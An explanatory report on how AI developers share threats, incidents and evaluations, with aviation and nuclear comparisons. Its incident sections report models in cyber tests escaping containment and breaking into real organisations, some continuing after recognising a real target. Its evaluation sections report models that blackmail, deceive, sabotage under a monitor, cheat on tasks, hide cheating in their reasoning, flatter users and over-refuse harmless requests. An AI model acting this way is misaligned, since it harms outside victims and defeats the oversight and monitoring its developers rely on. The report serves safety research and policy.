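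The actions in the table are additional to anything the sender did on its own service, so they are decent evidence of adoption but weaker evidence about outcomes, because a banned offender can open another account. A few of Lantern's case studies give more detail about what sharing led to. In one, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be exploiting boys online while coaching children's football in the UK, and police arrested him. Another case involved companies, as well as users, in different countries. Meta shared a link to a file on MEGA, a storage service based in New Zealand. MEGA disabled the link, closed four accounts and sent details of related accounts back through Lantern. These cases show that sharing can produce such results, but the Tech Coalition selected them, so they don't show how often it does.

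Neither scheme has a known error rate. Companies withdraw signals from Lantern when the storage period ends as well as when a signal broke the rules, and the Tech Coalition records only the date and type of each withdrawn signal, not the reason. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that signals lose context when they pass between companies and that a mistake could lock someone out of several services. A false jailbreak report would do less damage, since it would mostly waste an engineer's time. But the Forum's members can also share information about suspected attackers, and a mistake there could lock an innocent person out of several AI services.

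GIFCT's members have commented on only about 2% of the hashes in its database. Nearly all of those comments agreed with the hash's labels and its inclusion, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so the rest could be less accurate. GIFCT worked with a terrorism research consortium on the recommendations about accuracy and transparency in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, and planned to carry them out during 2025.

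The number of hashes in the database is also a poor guide to how much it covers. GIFCT reported about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025, the same figure that GIFCT (2025) gave for the year before, although the number of hashes had grown by 123,500. A single killing in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes. Jailbreaks would be even easier to overcount, because a company can reword one technique many times. If the Forum starts publishing totals, it should count distinct techniques and how many of them recipients have blocked.

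### How much each company would learn

The value of pooling threat information depends on how much of it the participants already share. Some evidence comes from computer security, where companies buy threat intelligence feeds, lists of indicators such as the web addresses and files that attackers use. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors. Only 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators appeared in the second's feed, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's.

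The vendors might have been following different attackers, so *A different cup of TI?* also examined 22 groups that both claimed to track. The average overlap was still only 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor had it about a month before the other on average. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* reported that the commercial feeds also overlapped with each free feed by less than 1%.

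AI companies gain more from pooling jailbreaks when fewer of them overlap. Suppose two companies have each found 100 jailbreaks. Each gains 40 by sharing if 60 are the same, and 96 if only 4 are the same.

Low overlap also suggests that both companies are missing a lot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method works here:

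total jailbreaks ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

If two companies have each found 100 jailbreaks and 60 are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100 ÷ 60, or about 167, and together they know 84% of them. If only 4 are the same, the estimated total is 2,500, and together they know only 8%. If six companies each found 100 of those 2,500 independently and pooled them, each would know about 540, more than five times as many as before, but almost four in five of the 2,500 would remain unknown to all six. Companies in that position should pool what they have, but they also need defences that work against jailbreaks nobody has reported.

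The calculation assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find and that the companies search independently. Real companies probably find the easy ones first, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Overlap can also be low because the lists are full of junk. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019) measured a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found significant problems with both accuracy and coverage. A recipient gains little from 96 new entries if most are wrong or irrelevant to its systems.

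Pooling can also benefit one firm much more than another. The percentages that Bouwman and colleagues found imply that the second vendor's feed was about ten times as long as the first's. Merging the feeds would have given the first vendor nearly eleven times as many indicators as it had before, but the second only about 9% more. A company in the second vendor's position has good reason to worry about free-riding.

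AI companies probably have more in common than these vendors, because their models make similar mistakes, but a jailbreak that one company learned about from its users may still be new to another. The Forum's members could check this by recording, for each report they receive, whether they already knew about the jailbreak and whether it worked on their own models. These figures wouldn't help an attacker much, and they would show whether sharing gives members anything they couldn't easily have found themselves.

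### The proposed US sharing centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a broader scheme, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Many American industries already have an ISAC, through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first to focus on a technology instead of a sector. AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats with each other and the government, which could then warn businesses and infrastructure operators about new malware or flaws in AI models.

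In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft plan for the centre was under government review and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The government has not announced an opening since.

Some organisations that already run sharing schemes doubt that AI needs a new one. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the information technology industry's existing centre, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Both have an interest in the answer because a new centre could compete with their own. But the Forum's channel reaches only six companies, and a bank or hospital that runs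 those companies' models gets no direct warning from it.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the things that could improve AI security, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are judgements about what sharing could achieve and don't measure its effects so far.

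The US government has moved faster on a related problem. In July 2026 it set up a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share software vulnerabilities found by AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle checks their reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to the companies that can fix them. Unlike the Forum, which deals with weaknesses in AI models, Gold Eagle deals with weaknesses in ordinary software, such as a hospital's database. Still, its records of duplicates could show how often different AI developers find the same flaw.

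The AI-ISAC's prospects also depend on matters outside the AI industry. Voluntary sharing with the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026), and the act was close to expiring in mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA's future influence is also unclear. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal to make it the lead agency for protecting the AI industry, but a former homeland security official predicted a turf war over the role. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House had left CISA out of the new task force.

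Even if the AI-ISAC opens, it may do little for cross-border collaboration. The Action Plan describes the centre's purpose as sharing threat information across US critical infrastructure, so a French AI developer or a Japanese bank would benefit only if the centre admitted foreign companies or passed on its warnings.

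## Learning from other firms' incidents

Threat sharing mostly concerns attackers. Sharing information about incidents is harder because the company that knows most about an accident is usually the one that caused it, and rivals, customers and regulators may use its admission against it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use three terms interchangeably for what companies do with this kind of knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum separated them in a brief of May 2026:

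| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone finds a problem |
| Who informs whom | Companies, researchers and governments inform each other | A company informs an authority, usually because the law requires it | The company's own teams work with those affected |
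| Purpose | Prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |

The Frontier Model Forum handles information sharing and has no part in mandatory reporting.

Near misses suit voluntary channels because a reporting law needs a threshold, and most near misses fall below it. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, makes loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. An authority that required reports of every anomaly would get too many to read. Often, only the people involved know about a near miss, so an authority that punishes those who come forward will also receive few reports.

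A wider reporting law would burden the Forum's members, so they have their own reasons to prefer voluntary channels. The drawback of these channels is that a company can decide its own incident isn't worth mentioning.

### The containment incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack by giving it a simulated network to break into. In 2026 several developers discovered that models taking these tests had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems, mostly while still trying to complete the exercise. The dates below come mainly from accounts by the organisations involved, especially OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

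| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discloses that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its cyber tests, searches 141,006 past runs and finds three intrusions |
| 25–28 July | Models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) act against real people and organisations |
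| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, the company that built the tests in question |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an intrusion by OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes the Irregular and AISI cases |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an intrusion during an Irregular test |
| 18 September | Google confirms three intrusions from May, also during an Irregular test |

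Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own records, and it urged other developers to do the same. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own tests had found no such intrusions, though it didn't explain what had prompted the scan. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also checked and found unauthorised edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents, according to a chronology by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

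Publishing its first incident probably also led OpenAI to learn of a second one eight days later. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had reviewed its own logs after working on the problem with a customer, and had then notified OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test.

This counts as adoption because Anthropic did something it would not otherwise have done, at least not that week. There is also some evidence about outcomes, since the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and could now start repairs.

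AISI was slower to react. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began a cyber test with internet access deliberately switched on and no monitoring designed to watch the models in real time. AISI's *Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it and have found no resulting harm. They admitted that they had not reconsidered their judgement about internet access soon enough.

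Of those 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. By 24 July Anthropic had found, in its own records, an intrusion by the same model, but it published nothing until the 30th, and neither organisation's announcement mentions a private warning. A phone call on the 24th might have been more useful than the report six days later. The Forum's agreement seems to cover such findings, because it lists model autonomy among the capabilities of concern, but AISI isn't a member of the Forum, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's first report mentions using the agreement.

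Incident reports published quickly can mislead other firms. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. It revised this account in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. A company that acted only on the July version might have checked its network settings but not its models.

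Anthropic's first search had also missed some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Warnings can also fail to spread within a single company. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

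Google knew about its intrusions in July but confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had judged public disclosure unnecessary. Its silence also withheld good news, since Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases after determining that the companies were real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised a real target and continued. Anyone training models to stop in such cases would want to know why the two behaved differently.

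OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. On 16 September it published six more cases and a framework for disclosing others, including problems it has not yet fixed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had reported a similar incident months after it happened. Public disclosure can therefore share lessons between countries that the Forum's private channel does not connect.

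### One supplier, several customers

Irregular built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's intrusions and in incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google. In each case, the models had internet access they were not supposed to have. Four rival developers therefore shared a weakness unrelated to how they built their models.

The shared supplier explains only part of what happened. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) pointed out that the supplier linked fewer of the incidents than it first appeared, because Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. AISI ran its own test and had intentionally left internet access on. In all the cases, testers gave capable models a hacking task, removed some of their usual safeguards and did not watch them closely enough. A developer that stopped using Irregular would still have had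 that problem.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular maintained that all the later disclosures concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario. But Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He added that outsiders could not test anything in Irregular's post.

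A shared supplier can pass on a warning quickly because it knows which customers used the same test. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. But a supplier's customers also expect discretion. Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing its account in August. Google's case was still secret then, so readers could not tell that a fourth developer was affected.

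Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. It also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. Three of its staff had already backed incident sharing as co-authors of the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues.

### A warning about models' written reasoning

Open publication spread one lesson between developers about monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it for writing that it planned to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so they advised developers not to train directly against the reasoning.

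In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations took up the warning in a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al.). They called the ability to read a model's reasoning fragile and asked developers to consider how their training choices might damage it.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google used the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

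Google's stated policy is the best evidence of adoption here, but Google could have reached it without OpenAI's paper. The joint paper shows what some Google employees believed, but not that Google changed how it trains models. A training plan that a company changed after reading the warning would be much stronger evidence, but companies rarely publish such plans. Google's figures are more useful as confirmation of OpenAI's findings, because they come from a different company's model.

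OpenAI also broke its own rule by accident. According to a forum post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, it disclosed in May 2026 that it had graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor. It fixed the error, expanded its automatic detection of such mistakes and asked three outside groups to review the case. The detection system may be more useful to other developers than the original warning, since both companies knew the rule and still broke it.

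### The aviation record

Airlines have a much longer history of sharing near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

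The US now collects near misses in several ways:

1. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. Accidents and crimes get no such protection.
2. Airline staff report problems to their employer, and a committee that includes the FAA decides what to do about them.
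3. Airlines analyse recorded flight data for signs of danger, such as unstable approaches to a runway.
4. Since 2007 a programme called ASIAS has pooled reports and flight data from many airlines without identifying them.
5. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry set up in the late 1990s, uses the results to choose the most serious risks, agree on remedies and track whether members carry them out. Its members include the European manufacturer Airbus as well as Boeing.

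CAST's remedies included better operating procedures, cockpit systems that warn of terrain ahead, and pilot training for loss of control. The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, slightly more than CAST's target of 80%.

It is unclear how much of that came from sharing. The FAA credits CAST's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and does not separate their effects. Doing so would be hard because they overlap. For example, CAST promoted terrain warning systems, and the FAA also made them compulsory. CAST also started after some unusually bad years (two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people), so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

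CAST's early work relied mainly on accident investigations. ASIAS started pooling flight data only near the end of the period, so pooled data cannot explain most of the 83%. The figure is therefore better evidence for studying accidents together and following up on remedies than for pooling near misses.

US airlines then went almost sixteen years without a major passenger crash, until an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found records of 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft came extremely close. These records existed before the crash, but nobody acted on them in time to prevent it.

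### What AI lacks

The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it is the body that would otherwise punish them. Neither a rival nor an industry forum can offer an AI developer that protection. The Record noted that the intrusions of 2026 may raise questions under computer misuse and data protection law. The victims could also sue.

The proposal closest to aviation's system is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published it for comment in August. SAFE would analyse reports, notify those affected and identify recurring failures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. Even if its members promised confidentiality, a regulator could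 still act.

Aviation also protects individuals who report incidents, whereas disclosure in AI usually depends on the company. Under OpenAI's new framework, researchers send cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. If managers see no problem, an AI engineer has no equivalent of NASA's aviation reporting system to use.

AI companies have not agreed on what counts as an incident either. Anthropic counted seven test runs as four incidents, while AISI counted ten runs as one. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) evidently uses a much broader definition. Google did not regard Gemini's intrusions as misalignment, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

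Incident rates are hard to compare without common definitions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found intrusions in about 1 run in 23,500. These rates don't show whose tests were safer, because AISI had allowed internet access and counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. Airlines can compare fatal accidents per million flights because they agree on what counts as a fatal accident and a flight.

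Airlines also cannot choose whether the NTSB investigates a crash, whereas AI developers choose their investigators and negotiate the terms. Anthropic has given METR broad access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. A developer with more to hide could refuse such an agreement.

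## Firms testing and reviewing each other

A company can also ask a rival to look for faults in its models before they cause an incident. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the testing the first major exercise of its kind between two developers. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's account.

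### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All six were already on sale, and the testers reached them through the API that paying customers use. Each company relaxed some of its models' safety filters, because the filters would have blocked many test questions. The results therefore describe the models with weaker filters than usual, and ChatGPT or Claude may have behaved better in ordinary use.

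| Tester | What the test involved | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret from a user who tries to extract it | Both Claude models scored 100%, as did o3 |
| OpenAI | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without access to the web | Claude refused up to 70% of them, and was often wrong when it did answer |
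| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, each run 100 times | Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least, with almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Over 1,000 long conversations with a simulated user, some asking for help with crimes | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, while o3 mostly resisted |
| Anthropic | Harmless requests in the same conversations | o3 wrongly refused in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
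| Anthropic | Fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail | o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1% |
| Anthropic | Secret sabotage while another model keeps watch | Claude succeeded more often, mainly because it coped better with the test software |

The most serious findings concerned misuse. When their instructions encouraged them to comply, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things, though the requests had to include more elaborate excuses. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 congratulated a simulated user who had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and believed that a friend could put out street lights by walking under them.

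OpenAI's staff noticed that o3's written reasoning typically showed when it planned to lie, while Opus 4's seemed to avoid language about lying even when the model went on to deceive. This difference matters for monitoring. Anthropic could not make the same check on OpenAI's models, because it had no access to their private reasoning.

Both companies had trouble testing unfamiliar models. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked a polite refusal as a failure, more often for Claude. OpenAI's staff found the errors by reading the answers. Publishing the raw scores would have made a competitor look worse than it was. The companies showed each other their results before publication, partly to prevent such misunderstandings.

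The two companies probably did not go easy on each other, though companies that expect to test each other again might be tempted to. Their reports contain specific criticism, and each company published results in which the other's models beat its own.

It is much less clear that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI said GPT-5 was better on sycophancy, misuse and made-up facts. Bowman and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and that Anthropic had changed the standing instructions it gives Claude. Neither company credited the other's tests with these changes. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. GPT-5 also came out only about a month after the testing ended, so most of the work on it had probably already been done.

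Both companies said the exercise had helped them examine or improve their own evaluations. But Anthropic expected joint work to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in another company's models. It thought publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers, and it had already released its sabotage test and blackmail scenarios.

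### How much a second tester catches

A rival's tests are useful to the extent that they catch flaws the developer's own tests miss. Suppose each company misses a share *m* of the serious flaws in a model. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one company's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same flaws. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

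m² + r × m(1 − m).

The first term is the chance that both companies miss a flaw if their blind spots are unrelated, and the second is the extra risk from blind spots they share. If *m* is 0.3 and *r* is 0, the result is 0.09. If *r* is 0.5, it is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. A developer that would miss 30 of 100 flaws alone would be left with 9 after an independent second test, but with 19 or 20 if the second tester shared many of its blind spots.

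A weaker tester can still be useful. If the developer misses 30% of flaws, a rival unfamiliar with the model misses 60%, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. That is slightly better than the 0.195 for a tester as skilled as the developer whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety tests, and the 2025 exercise provides only indirect evidence. OpenAI said many of Anthropic's tests were close to its own research agenda, which suggests a correlation well above zero. But Anthropic also tested for things OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whether a model would leak evidence of wrongdoing to journalists. The two companies could estimate *r* quite easily by testing the same model separately and comparing the flaws they found.

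Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so companies that all hand their testing to AI may become more likely to miss the same flaws. In its main test, for example, Anthropic used one Claude model to play the user and another to score the conversations.

The formula also assumes that the developer fixes whatever its rival finds. With a correlation of 0.5, the second tester catches 10 or 11 of the 30 missed flaws. If the developer fixes only half of those, about 25 of the 30 remain.

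### Plans to test rivals' models again

OpenAI and Anthropic later considered a more formal arrangement, first reported on 21 September 2026 in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reported that the agreement would have been legally binding.

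Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint reported that the talks were continuing, while AzerNEWS reported that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the deal before OpenAI's security incidents of the summer. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and then been "abandoned for unknown reasons", but his source was a podcast's summary of other reporting. Neither company has announced a signed agreement.

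The promise not to keep data addresses the fear that a company testing a rival's model could use the thousands of answers it collects for distillation. Excluding unreleased models also protects secrets, but it means that testers can find flaws only after customers have started using the model.

Outsiders can already test models that are on sale, which limits what a deal between firms would add. The startup Gray Swan, for example, measured how often models cheat on a task to get a high score. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. Its list includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Such models have long replaced the ones in the 2025 exercise, whose scores are now only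 of historical interest.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wants rival companies to test each other's models before release. In July 2026 he suggested giving rivals one or two weeks to inspect a new model and warn the US and Chinese governments of any danger, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. In September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies as participants. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported him saying that xAI's competitors had not accepted the idea. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, praised it, but his praise does not commit any company to take part.

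Musk's plan would have firms work together across the border where collaboration is hardest, and it would catch flaws when finding them is most useful. It would also show every competitor how capable the new model is. A rival could raise a false alarm to gain a few weeks, or keep quiet about a real problem in the hope that others would go easy on its own model. A neutral party would have to decide which warnings were serious.

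Legal liability is also an obstacle. Musk argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. That would give companies a strong reason to act on warnings, but Ehsan pointed out that it also gives them a reason not to ask for any, since taking part in reviews creates written evidence that a company knew of a danger.

### What outside evaluators may publish

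Developers have been more willing to open their doors to third-party evaluators, who don't sell competing models. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, a firm that belongs to the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the company. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* set out:

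- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

Depending on the work, they may see source code, training data and unfinished models. A rival is unlikely to get nearly as much access. Faculty and Apollo both began in London, so these arrangements also cross a border, unlike the 2025 exercise between two San Francisco companies.

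Such deep access makes it harder to agree on what evaluators may tell the public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But on 13 October Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to competitors.

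Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts.

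Even with these replies, a conflict can remain, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model learned to deceive because of the way its developer rewarded it during training. The reward method may be commercially valuable, but if the report leaves it out, other developers won't learn what to avoid. If the report noted that the company made "major redactions", readers would at least know that something was missing.

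Evaluators may also hold back without being ordered to. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood said that no other cut had affected their conclusions, but they admitted to Reuters that in drafting and editing the report they had taken into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

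One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but lose a lot of useful experience, because an evaluator who has seen several companies from the inside can recognise a mistake that each of them thinks is unique to it. METR has already had inside access at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A delay before staff move to a competitor, or a ban on sharing specified technical details, would protect much of the same information and lose less of that experience.

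More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In mid-November, Kumari wrote in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

### How nuclear operators review each other

Nuclear power companies have reviewed each other's plants for decades, and they keep most of the results secret. The American system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down. Later that year the US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. A review has roughly these steps:

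1. About every two years INPO sends a team to the plant, including engineers and managers on loan from other utilities.
2. For about two weeks the team watches people work, interviews them and reads their records.
3. It compares the plant with INPO's standards of excellence, which go beyond the legal minimum.
4. INPO reports the problems to the utility's management and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
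5. The utility says how it will fix the problems, and the next team checks.

The public does not see the report, so INPO relies on pressure from people who know how a plant has done. Chief executives learn at industry meetings which plants are doing well and which are lagging. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad review can cost a utility money even if nothing has gone wrong.

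Nuclear plant operators have an unusually direct stake in each other's safety. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every other operator has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*.

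Peer pressure sometimes worked only after a regulator stepped in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect on its managers. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

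American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one. INPO probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much. The regulator tightened its rules in the same period, and owners closed several troubled reactors, which raised the average for the rest. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised operating performance by about 10%. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

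Reviewers have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had grown for years while both INPO and the regulator were visiting the plant. Two sets of inspectors who depend on the same plant's records and staff can easily have a high *r*.

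The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extends peer review across borders. Operators founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and its members come from more than 30 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Teams from several countries visit a plant, compare it with common standards and give the operator a confidential report. WANO shows that companies from rival states can inspect each other's nuclear plants, at least when they don't compete for customers.

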